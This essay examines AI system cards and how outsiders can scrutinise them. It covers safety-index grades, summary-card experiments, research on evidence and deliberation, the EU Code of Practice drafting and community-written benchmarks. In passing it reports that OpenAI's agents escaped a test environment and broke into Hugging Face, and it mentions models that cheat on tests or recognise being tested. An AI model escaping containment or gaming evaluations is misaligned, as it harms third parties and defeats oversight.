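Some people who work on AI safety expect system cards to get worse just as they become more important, partly because developers will leave more of the writing to AI models. The problem will be drafts that are just good enough to be accepted, since staff won't trust bad drafts and good ones do no harm. As development speeds up, companies may also test early checkpoints instead of the model they sell, outsiders will have fewer days to respond, and more of each argument will depend on trade secrets.

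The main worry about system cards is developers' incentives. As models become more dangerous, a developer has to stretch the evidence further to call them safe, and governments become more willing to intervene if it doesn't. A company in a close race would then have reasons to reassure its own government, foreign governments, the public and its employees. Better AI could make the cards more reliable by repeating experiments and reading far more of the test transcripts. As the cards come to matter more, developers may also put more effort into them, and more outsiders will want to read them. People who raise this worry expect the pressure to reassure to outweigh these improvements.

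So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk in September 2026, though leaving it unchanged would have been easier. But Simula's reviewers found setbacks under a reassuring headline and noticed that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination. The point about incentives has the best support. California used OpenAI's own disclosures when it sued the company, which may give developers a reason to disclose less.

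The proposed remedy is for outsiders to scrutinise cards systematically. A reviewer would check whether each conclusion follows from its premises and look for other explanations, such as the model knowing it was being tested. Where a card relies on somebody else's test, the reviewer would ask the people who built it how they interpret the result. SecureBio, for example, could have commented on the format OpenAI used for SecureBio's virology questions. The reviewer would also keep a ranked list of improvements and send it to the staff who write the cards. Those staff may sincerely believe a model is safe when the evidence is weak, and outsiders can see this more easily.

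Critics mostly target companies that publish something. Suppose one developer admits that it accidentally trained a model on data it had meant to exclude, and argues that this did little harm, while its rival publishes nothing. If reviewers criticize only the first developer, both will learn to keep quiet. Reviewers should therefore also point out that the rival hasn't revealed whether it made the same mistake, and they should never treat a shoddy card more harshly than no card. This is good advice but hard to follow, since journalists have nothing to quote from a developer that publishes nothing.

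### Giving companies grades

A scorecard partly solves this problem, because a company that publishes nothing gets a low mark. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from model cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results overall and in three of the domains ("existential safety" means a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control):

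| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | F |
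| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose, while this index also covers their conduct. It is much easier to read than a system card, but a single grade hides details that matter to affected people. For example, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, although Meta ranks above them overall. The current-harms grade includes scores on public safety tests, user privacy and, for the first time, military use and the handling of serious incidents.

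Small differences can change a grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, missing a C+ by 0.02. It would have kept its C+ if one of the seven reviewers had scored it about 0.14 higher overall, which is half the usual gap between neighbouring grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were divided.

OpenAI also ranked first in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied outside testers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. None of the six risk assessment indicators covers keeping a model inside its test environment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned prospective buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

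Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of the grading panel share its concerns. Nobody on the panel represents patients or workers, though one member founded Encode, a youth-led campaign group. A panel of hospital managers or trade unionists might weigh current harms more heavily than existential safety and produce a different ranking.

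Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) so that customers can adapt the models and add their own controls. The criticism is fair for one indicator, on protecting safeguards from customers who retrain a model. But Mistral also failed on risk assessment and governance, and a company that publishes weights can still test its models and write a safety framework. Z.ai, which also publishes weights, scored more than twice as high.

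The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial pressure to cut corners. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, pointing out that more than half of them now answer it. Participation did rise from almost nothing, but it has not risen recently. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition and five of nine in this one.

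The summer edition also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. All four had answered the survey, and they received the highest grades. They may have retreated less than they would have without the Index, but the embarrassment of a C+ was evidently not enough to stop them.

### Whether a shorter document helps lay readers

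If affected people don't read long reports, a company could give them a one-page summary instead. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Impact Assessment Card*. They reviewed existing labels, such as those on food, and ran three focus groups with 12 people in all to find out what the page should contain. Their card gives the AI system's purpose and legal risk level, the benefits and risks for each group of people, what the company has done about the risks, and what data the system collects. The bottom of the card lists the responsible company's address and a way to report a problem, which a patient or shopper may need more than test scores.

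For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. They invented two systems for a supermarket, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Each participant read about one system on a card and the other in a conventional impact report, which covered the same material at greater length. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed it, asking them to remove it or thanking them. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

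| | Email quality: report | Email quality: card | Time: report | Time: card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

In every group, people who had the card wrote better emails in less time than people who had the report. Members of the public with the card also wrote better emails than compliance experts with the report, which is a strong result for the shorter format.

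But developers gained more from the card than the public did (1.36 points against 1.01), so the public's lag grew from 0.26 points to 0.61. The best-informed readers seem to get the most out of both clear and confusing documents. A company or regulator that wants to close the gap between experts and the public can't rely on better summaries alone.

An email earned a high rating if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and drew on varied arguments about risks, benefits and safeguards. The card sets these out in a grid, so a reader could do well by going down the list. The ratings show that people used the information, but not that they reached a wise decision or that a supermarket would take any notice. Some participants, including experts, found the card too thin and worried that something was missing.

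It is reasonable to worry about summaries, because whoever writes one decides what to leave out. Someone with only a one-page summary of the Mythos 5 card would probably have seen the reassuring headline and none of the setbacks that Simula's reviewers found. Bogucka and colleagues put a code on their card linking to the full report, which helps anyone with time to check. They also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. If lower trust is a sensible response to the facts, a company has a commercial reason to prefer the long version.

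It is also much easier to write a card for a supermarket camera than for a frontier model, because the camera's purpose, its operator and the people it affects are all known. The developer of a general model can't list everyone who might be affected by what its customers build. A hospital could write such a card for its triage tool far more easily than OpenAI could for Astra.

### Whether seeing a system gives power over it

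All these uses assume that information helps outsiders to change what companies do. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned this in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), arguing that people often treat the ability to look inside a system as if it were the ability to understand and govern it. Several of the ten limits of transparency they listed apply to system cards. Disclosure may not change who holds power, and if a company reveals a fault and nobody can make it respond, people may become cynical. A company can also bury an important fact in a mass of unimportant ones. Finally, transparency relies on individuals to find the information, interpret it and switch to another provider, which some people can't do. A patient in an ambulance, for example, can't choose a hospital by its triage software.

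Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the whole system of companies, rules, users and machines and ask who is accountable for it, instead of expecting to find the answer in the software. They were not arguing for more secrecy.

Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody can apply pressure without it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring its safety framework only because OpenAI had published the framework. The parliamentarians held Google to a public promise, and the Index takes much of its evidence from the cards. The reply is correct but consistent with the critique, because any force behind these complaints had to come from outside the documents, whether from a seat in Parliament, newspapers willing to print a grade, or an attorney general with the power to sue.

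The main disagreement is over whether disclosure leads to stronger measures or replaces them. A lawyer in the Kawakami study suspected that companies point to their documents to head off regulation. California's experience partly fits that suspicion, since SB 53 replaced a stronger bill. Illinois later passed a law that goes further than California's and requires audits. But Illinois legislators may have wanted audits anyway, so one state is weak evidence that disclosure leads to stronger measures.

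A right to see a document does little for affected people unless someone has to answer them. New York City's hiring law gave candidates a document to read, but the city enforced the law weakly, so they had almost nobody to take a complaint to.

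## Reading the same material and discussing it: what experiments show

The invented virology case left open whether reading the same clear report is enough to bring people's views closer together, or whether they also have to discuss it. Nobody seems to have tested this with a system card. The closest evidence comes from similar experiments by psychologists and political scientists on the death penalty, gun laws and local taxes.

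### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The most famous result is discouraging. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. The students saw each study's result, then its method and some criticisms. They rated the studies and how far their own views had changed, on a scale from -8 to 8.

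In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. Supporters rated the first study 3.1 points higher for quality than the second, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After reading both, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

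The design had two weaknesses. The students judged how much their own minds had changed, and the researchers did not compare their views before and after. No comparison group read something else, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people, using the original method, and found the same pattern with even larger shifts. But they also found that the polarisation did not appear in any earlier study that compared views before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a replication from 1996, called genuine polarisation "real but infrequent". Some people who seem to polarise have only moved from no opinion to a mild one.

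Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can polarise even when they read the evidence without bias. For example, if a new AI model cheats in fewer tests than the previous one, a reader who trusts the tests will be reassured, while one who suspects that newer models recognise when they are being tested may become more worried. Their views move apart because they started with different beliefs about how the tests work, and neither has reasoned badly.

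### What happened when researchers added a comparison group

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) randomly assigned what participants read. One of its three experiments reused the death penalty materials with 686 people (the corrected figure in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*). Each participant read two invented studies. Some got two that favoured the death penalty, some got two that went against it, and others got a mixed or inconclusive pair.

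People who read the mixed pair of studies believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more strongly, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two inconclusive studies. Both supporters and opponents shifted in this direction, although the supporters' shift was small enough to be due to chance. The mixed evidence did not push the two sides further apart.

One-sided evidence had a larger effect. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in it by about one point among both supporters and opponents, so the gap between them stayed at 2.2 points. By Guess and Coppock's estimates, supporters who read two unfavourable studies averaged about 4.4, and those who read two favourable ones averaged about 5.4. For opponents, the averages were about 2.2 and 3.2.

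Participants' views on policy moved less than their beliefs about the facts. Opponents of the death penalty became one point more willing to believe that it deters crime, but their support for it rose by only 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. Many of them presumably objected to executions for reasons unrelated to the murder rate.

The other two experiments covered gun control and the minimum wage. The gun study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Most views barely changed. The clearest effect was among people who favoured stricter gun laws, whose support fell by seven or eight percentage points when they saw evidence against such laws. In the minimum wage study, 1,169 people watched videos. Those who had wanted a high minimum wage lowered their preferred figure by about $1.70 after two videos against an increase,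 compared with people who saw one video from each side. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock followed up on two of the experiments at least ten days later and found the effects weaker but still present.

These are averages, so a few people may have reacted the other way. Participants also had to look at material they might have avoided at home. Guess and Coppock suspected that evidence could still polarise people in a dispute where the sides routinely insult each other. A later experiment, *Confronting Core Issues*, supports that suspicion. The researchers asked people for the political position they cared about most, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against it. Polarisation appeared only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

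People with strong political views still seem to respond to evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) describes two studies with 6,181 Americans, designed jointly by researchers with competing theories about this. Dolan (2025), in *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?*, reports that conservatives and people at the political extremes changed their beliefs only very slightly less than others did.

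### When a table threatens the reader's politics

Readers also have to understand the evidence, and here the research has been harder to repeat. The best-known study is Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. It gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. For some, the table was about a skin cream and whether rashes got better or worse. For others, it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns and whether crime went up or down. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table:

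| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The last column, which the participants did not see, shows the opposite. Across all versions of Kahan and colleagues' problem, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

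People with high numerical ability did much better than others on the skin cream problem, but on the gun ban problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among people with low numerical ability, those whose side the gun data favoured were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those on the other side. Among people with high ability, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people with high ability work harder on the numbers when they dislike the obvious reading and stop early when they like it. If so, teaching the public more statistics would make some disputes worse.

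Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested this with twice as many people, 2,355, and five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes. The sample was nationally representative, and one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that it was adequate. People were biased, as they were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerical ability improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not people liked the answer. On gun control, the topic of the original study, more numerate people were, if anything, less biased. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people given similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

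The newer and larger study deserves more weight, particularly since several smaller replications had also failed. Its results still show a modest bias towards welcome answers, and many people can't interpret a table of four numbers. The second problem is easier to fix, because report writers can add a column of percentages.

### Citizens' juries and the change before the talking

In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people spends several days on a public question. They hear and question witnesses, discuss the matter among themselves and report their conclusions. If discussion is what changes jurors' minds, their views should shift during that stage.

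Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied an Australian citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in Queensland. They found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion afterwards. They call much of what happened in the earlier phase "deliberation within". A juror who listens to a conservationist and then to a local resident has to weigh their arguments in her own head, and may have made up her mind before the discussion starts.

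The study covered only one jury, and the information phase always came first, so any opinion that was easy to change could have changed before the discussion began. The jurors also knew they would soon have to explain their views to each other, which probably made them pay more attention than someone reading the same papers alone. The study is good evidence that much of a jury's work is private thinking, but much weaker evidence that reading the papers could replace the meeting.

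*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery, argues that jurors should see balanced evidence and then judge separately, because discussion can spread one person's mistake to everyone. The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the most confident member, the group will be right only 60% of the time.

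But people in a discussion also share information. If that raised each person's chance of being right from 60% to above 75%, the group would do better than if its members had voted separately, even if they all ended up with the same opinion. Condorcet's argument also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the model helps beginners grow a virus. There is no correct answer to whether a doubled risk of an outbreak is worth accepting to save 30 lives a year, and jurors who vote on that separately never have to hear from the person who would bear the risk.

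### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which makes it easier to measure the effects of discussion. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and put questions to experts. At one such poll described in Democracy Journal, they filled out long surveys at the end on how their views had changed, and took no vote.

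*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment within a poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport, which people in the area already argued about, and whether neighbouring towns should share revenue, which hardly anyone had thought about. Half discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half started with the airport. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing papers but only half had discussed the airport, so any difference between the halves at that point must come from the sessions.

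The sessions changed views about the airport only slightly, and views about revenue sharing much more. Discussion seems to change views most among people who have not yet settled on an opinion. It should therefore be useful for members of the public considering AI evaluations, since few of them have fixed views on the subject, and less useful for campaigners and company staff.

Participants heard expert answers and also talked with each other, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. It was also small. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part. With about 66 in each half, a difference of up to about 17 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance. The 13% who came were probably more interested in local politics than the rest.

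In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to discuss five major national issues over a long weekend. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that participants' policy views moved closer together across party lines and that they became less hostile to the other party.

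America in One Room is more encouraging for anyone who wants people to converge, since the two sides moved in parallel in Guess and Coppock's experiments. It doesn't isolate discussion, though. The control group had no briefing papers, experts or meals with people from the other party, and any of these might have made the difference. New Haven is the better test of what the sessions add to reading, while America in One Room better tests whether the full program works.

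### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can help a group decide even if its members' answers move no closer together. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) studies a kind of agreement that other writers call meta-agreement, in which people agree on what the dispute is about without agreeing on the answer. It is separate from agreement on what a test measured, what the result shows, what risk is acceptable or what to do.

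Meta-agreement matters because majority voting can break down without it. Suppose three people have to decide who may ask an AI model about viruses: everybody (open), vetted laboratories only (vetted) or nobody (blocked). They rank the options before and after a discussion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | open, vetted, blocked | open, vetted, blocked |
| Ben | vetted, blocked, open | vetted, blocked, open |
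| Chloe | blocked, open, vetted | blocked, vetted, open |

Before the discussion, open beats vetted by two votes to one (Ana and Chloe), vetted beats blocked (Ana and Ben), and blocked beats open (Ben and Chloe). Whatever the group chooses, two of the three would prefer another option. The result depends on the order in which the chair holds the votes. If the chair starts with open against vetted, open wins and then loses to blocked. If the chair starts with vetted against blocked, vetted wins and then loses to open.

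Chloe's ranking causes the circle. Ana and Ben both see a question about how tightly to restrict access, and they like an option less the further it is from their favourite on that scale. Political scientists call such rankings single-peaked. Chloe sees a question about fairness, because she thinks a vetting scheme would give large institutions a tool that small clinics can't have. If the company won't block the questions for everyone, she wants everyone to have the answers.

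During the discussion, Chloe learns that small clinics could apply for vetting too. She still wants a block, but vetted access is now her second choice. Vetted access then beats open access with the votes of Ben and Chloe, and beats a block with the votes of Ana and Ben. It wins whatever voting order the chair chooses, although nobody's first choice has changed.

List and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that the rankings moved closer to this single-peaked pattern. The change was larger on topics people had thought about less, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement on the answer did not fully explain it.

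Critics reply that meta-agreement requires participants to accept one way of framing the problem, and that people with unusual values may be the ones who give theirs up. Chloe's objection had a factual answer, so she lost nothing. The patients' group in the virology case might say that the real question is who carries the risk, which a scale from open to blocked can't express. If a chair persuades its members to use the scale anyway, the vote will be stable because the participants have stopped discussing their complaint.

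### Like-minded groups, unequal voices and fading effects

The standard objection to discussion is group polarisation, in which a group that already leans one way tends to lean further after talking. Members hear more arguments for their side than against it, and those who want the others' approval move towards the group's position.

The effect of discussion depends heavily on who takes part. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) studied forums in which more than 3,000 people in 19 communities discussed the federal budget deficit in small groups. The researchers used random assignment to groups to work out how the other people at a table affected each member's views. The pattern did not fit group polarisation. *Deliberative Distortions*, which covers small groups in a series of deliberative polls, also found no strong or regular tendency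 to polarise. In both studies, organisers mixed the tables and supplied arguments for several sides.

Most discussion of system cards lacks the features of these organised events. A developer's safety staff go over the draft with colleagues, and critics pick out its flaws on forums with other critics. Group polarisation is most likely under these conditions, so the favourable results from organised events don't apply.

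A related objection is that some people talk more and others defer to them. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton titled their essay on language and power, published in an American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, "Inequality is Always in the Room". Organisers reply that moderators can draw out quiet people. *Deliberative Distortions* tested whether groups moved towards the views of their more privileged members, and found that they did not do so routinely. That is reassuring about influence during the discussion, but the test can't detect inequality that existed before it began. Whoever wrote the briefing papers and the list of options has already decided what most of the discussion will be about.

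Some of the effects wear off when people go home, which is the last common objection, but the effects of reading wear off too. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* followed the participants in America in One Room for about a year and found that their voting intentions and actual votes differed from the control group's. It attributes the difference to the weekend having made participants more engaged in politics. These results don't show whether their opinions on the five issues lasted as well.

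None of this reaches people who weren't invited. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage could pass on the participants' reasons to everyone else. But people who read about a jury's conclusions haven't taken part in the discussion, and they have to decide whether to trust that account too.

### From a briefing paper to a system card

The experiments on reading give developers a good reason to publish results, because they show that people take account of information they don't like. There is little evidence that a critical finding only hardens opinions, as long as it is presented without insults.

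The death penalty experiments used fabricated studies, and people's views still moved towards them. Readers who got two favourable studies ended up a point higher than readers who got two unfavourable ones, because the experimenters had chosen what to show them. The developer chooses what readers see in a system card. If the summary is more reassuring than the results further inside, as Simula's reviewers said of the Mythos 5 card, most readers may well come to agree on a mistaken view. Agreement among people who have read one company's account is therefore poor evidence that the account is right.

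Some readers will discount a system card because of who wrote it. The experiments mostly can't show how much, because the invented studies came from academics the participants had no reason to suspect. Too much distrust would also be a problem, because even an honest card would then persuade nobody.

System cards are also much longer than the material in the experiments. Participants read a few pages or watched a few minutes of video, and the researchers made sure they saw all of it, which nobody can do with a 200-page card. The 59% who misread a table with four numbers had only that table to think about. Two people who have "read the card" may have read different parts, and each probably chose parts that suited what they already thought.

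Deliberative events address several of these problems at once, but their materials are very unlike a system card. The organisers of the budget forums drafted their briefing papers with a committee of 30 experts from across the political spectrum. Public deliberations on AI also need balanced materials. For a panel on an AI model, these might be the card's main claims next to METR's comments on them and a critic's. The panel would also need people to question. A reader who wonders how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities can only search the card, while a panel member can ask the person who ran the test, and the other members will hear the question even if the company refuses to answer.

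The participants in these studies were also free to change their minds. A voter at America in One Room lost nothing by conceding a point to someone from the other party. If a company lawyer conceded that a test was too weak to rule out a danger, the remark could be quoted in a lawsuit, and a campaigner who accepted the company's reading might have to explain it to her donors. Either could be persuaded and not say so. Experiments on ordinary citizens are therefore a reasonable guide to how patients or hospital staff would respond to a good discussion of a model's risks, but a much worse guide to how the people now arguing over system cards would respond.

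## Bringing affected people into setting and interpreting evaluations

The experiments suggest that patients and hospital staff could discuss a model's risks sensibly, but developers and governments rarely ask them. Outsiders could take part in choosing tests and thresholds, interpreting the results, and deciding how a company or government should respond. How much they can change also matters. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which presents a tool for teams that build AI systems, uses a scale from Delgado and colleagues. In consultation, a team asks people what they think, much as companies already do in user testing. In inclusion, those people influence the result. In collaboration, they are long-term partners who help decide what the system is for.

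### Who wrote Europe's Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which tells developers how to assess risks and report to the AI Office, was probably the largest attempt so far to let outsiders shape the rules for AI evaluations. The AI Act gave them unequal roles. Article 56, reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The AI Office must also aim to ensure that a code takes account of the interests of "affected persons", but the article gives them no role of their own in the drafting.

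The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024 and closed it on 25 August, during the holiday season. The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 people at the online opening meeting on 30 September, including developers, companies that build on their models, campaigners and academics. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they split into four working groups under independent experts appointed by the AI Office. After each draft, participants could comment at an online meeting or send written comments within two weeks. The plan was for three rounds, although an earlier Commission notice mentioned four.

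Thirteen experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They published the first draft in mid-November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, about two months late (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The schedule was tight. The Commission reported 354 written submissions on the first draft, and the experts had about three weeks after the two-week comment period to read them and write the second.

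Live discussion was harder still. If 1,000 people divide evenly into four groups and everyone in a group speaks for two minutes, one meeting lasts more than eight hours. The AI Office had to ration speaking time. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, reports that participants submitted questions beforehand through an online platform, voted for their favourites, and usually heard answers to the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 said they could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

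Voting on questions is a reasonable way to run a meeting of 250 people, but it works badly for small groups with a serious problem, because a question about deaf users, for example, needs votes from people who aren't deaf. Such groups could have looked for allies, but Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of the individual participants and never got one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Participants sometimes had to request a speaking slot on a document before they had received it, and many organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

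The chairs also invited developers to separate workshops, starting on 23 October 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory found 15 American companies on the reported list, nearly half of the total. The other organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that those organisations never received the promised minutes. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers announced there that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission confirms part of this in its notice on the third draft, which says the chairs were still planning to invite civil society organisations.

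The Commission denied any favouritism. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson said everyone taking part had an equal chance to be heard, through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, according to which developers were invited to workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. A better defence is that the Code is addressed mainly to developers, as the Commission explained when it announced the first workshop. The chairs needed to know which tests developers could carry out, because unworkable rules would protect no one. This justifies meeting the developers, but it doesn't explain why the groups speaking for children, writers and minorities had to wait until the text was nearly final.

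Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Both sides' numbers were right, since campaigners and others had far more people in the plenary, while developers had far more time with the chairs.

It's harder to show that this access changed the text. The best evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers would have to assess, from additional risks that they might consider. Google and Microsoft, in identically worded lobbying papers, asked the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list, and the third draft did so. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, but not that they persuaded the drafters, who were also working in a political climate hostile to regulation and may have had their own reasons for the change.

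Civil society participants protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter that also objected to voluntary measures on child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The letter did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. CAIDP, a research and advocacy group that belonged to three of the working groups, complained that the third draft had reduced what developers must tell the public. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Whether a signatory examines other risks, including those to fundamental rights, depends largely on how it searches for risks itself.

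Opinions of the whole process differ. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that parts of civil society accused the AI Office of giving American companies privileged influence, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that a few American companies regained privileged access near the end. WITNESS, a human rights group, called the final Code a significant step but criticised the closed meetings with industry. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that industry groups found the Code too restrictive while civil society found the drafters too deferential to companies. Complaints from both sides do not show that the process was balanced, since a lopsided process would produce them too.

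*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code and that developers have considerable discretion in carrying it out. Civil society's role was consultation rather than collaboration, with some marginal influence. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that even this was more than the law required. Nobody outside the companies gained a say over any particular threshold, because the Code has each developer propose its own and justify it to the AI Office.

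### Letting communities write the tests

Communities can write their own evaluations instead of asking to take part in someone else's. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer AI, runs a platform called Weval for this purpose. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that tests of reasoning and dangerous capabilities are improving fast, while tests of how a model does in a particular place or job lag behind. Its examples are needs that CIP heard about rather than finished tests. Activists in Taiwan want to know whether a model can summarise policy proposals without a partisan slant, and support networks for domestic violence victims in Mexico want to know whether it can keep up counselling in Spanish with trauma survivors.

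To create a Weval test, someone writes a "blueprint" containing the prompts to give the model and a rubric for marking its answers. If the Mexican network wrote one, a prompt might have a woman ask for help and mention that her husband reads her phone. A general-purpose marker would probably reward a kind reply with a list of helplines. The network could take marks off for the same reply, because her husband might see the list and hurt her. People who do this work every day know about such risks, which a developer's staff could easily miss.

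The existing blueprints cover subjects such as safety in mental health conversations and legal reasoning in particular regions. Weval combines the results into leaderboards, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hopes that it will do for evaluation what Wikipedia did for knowledge. Like other combined scores, these can hide individual failures. A model that fails the Mexican test and passes forty others will look fine at the top of the table. CIP's staff also warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can swing a result, which is a problem for volunteers' tests as much as for companies'. Blueprints also set no binding threshold, so a developer can learn that its model put the woman in danger and do nothing.

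The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) took part in a more developed project in India called Samiksha, with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian organisation that collects language data. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* explains that laboratories in San Francisco, drawing mostly on English-language data, shape how chatbots answer people elsewhere, and that Samiksha was meant to work from the bottom up. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the benchmark with civil society organisations and community members to test chatbots on health questions. The community's role went beyond consultation, since its members had a say in what to test, how to write the questions and how to score the answers.

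Samiksha doesn't bind chatbot developers either, but a buyer could give it force. If a state health service bought only chatbots that reached a minimum score, companies would have to meet the community's standard for a good answer to sell to it. The people who wrote the questions would also need a say in the minimum score, or the health service would be setting the threshold without them, as developers do now.

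### Interpreting results together

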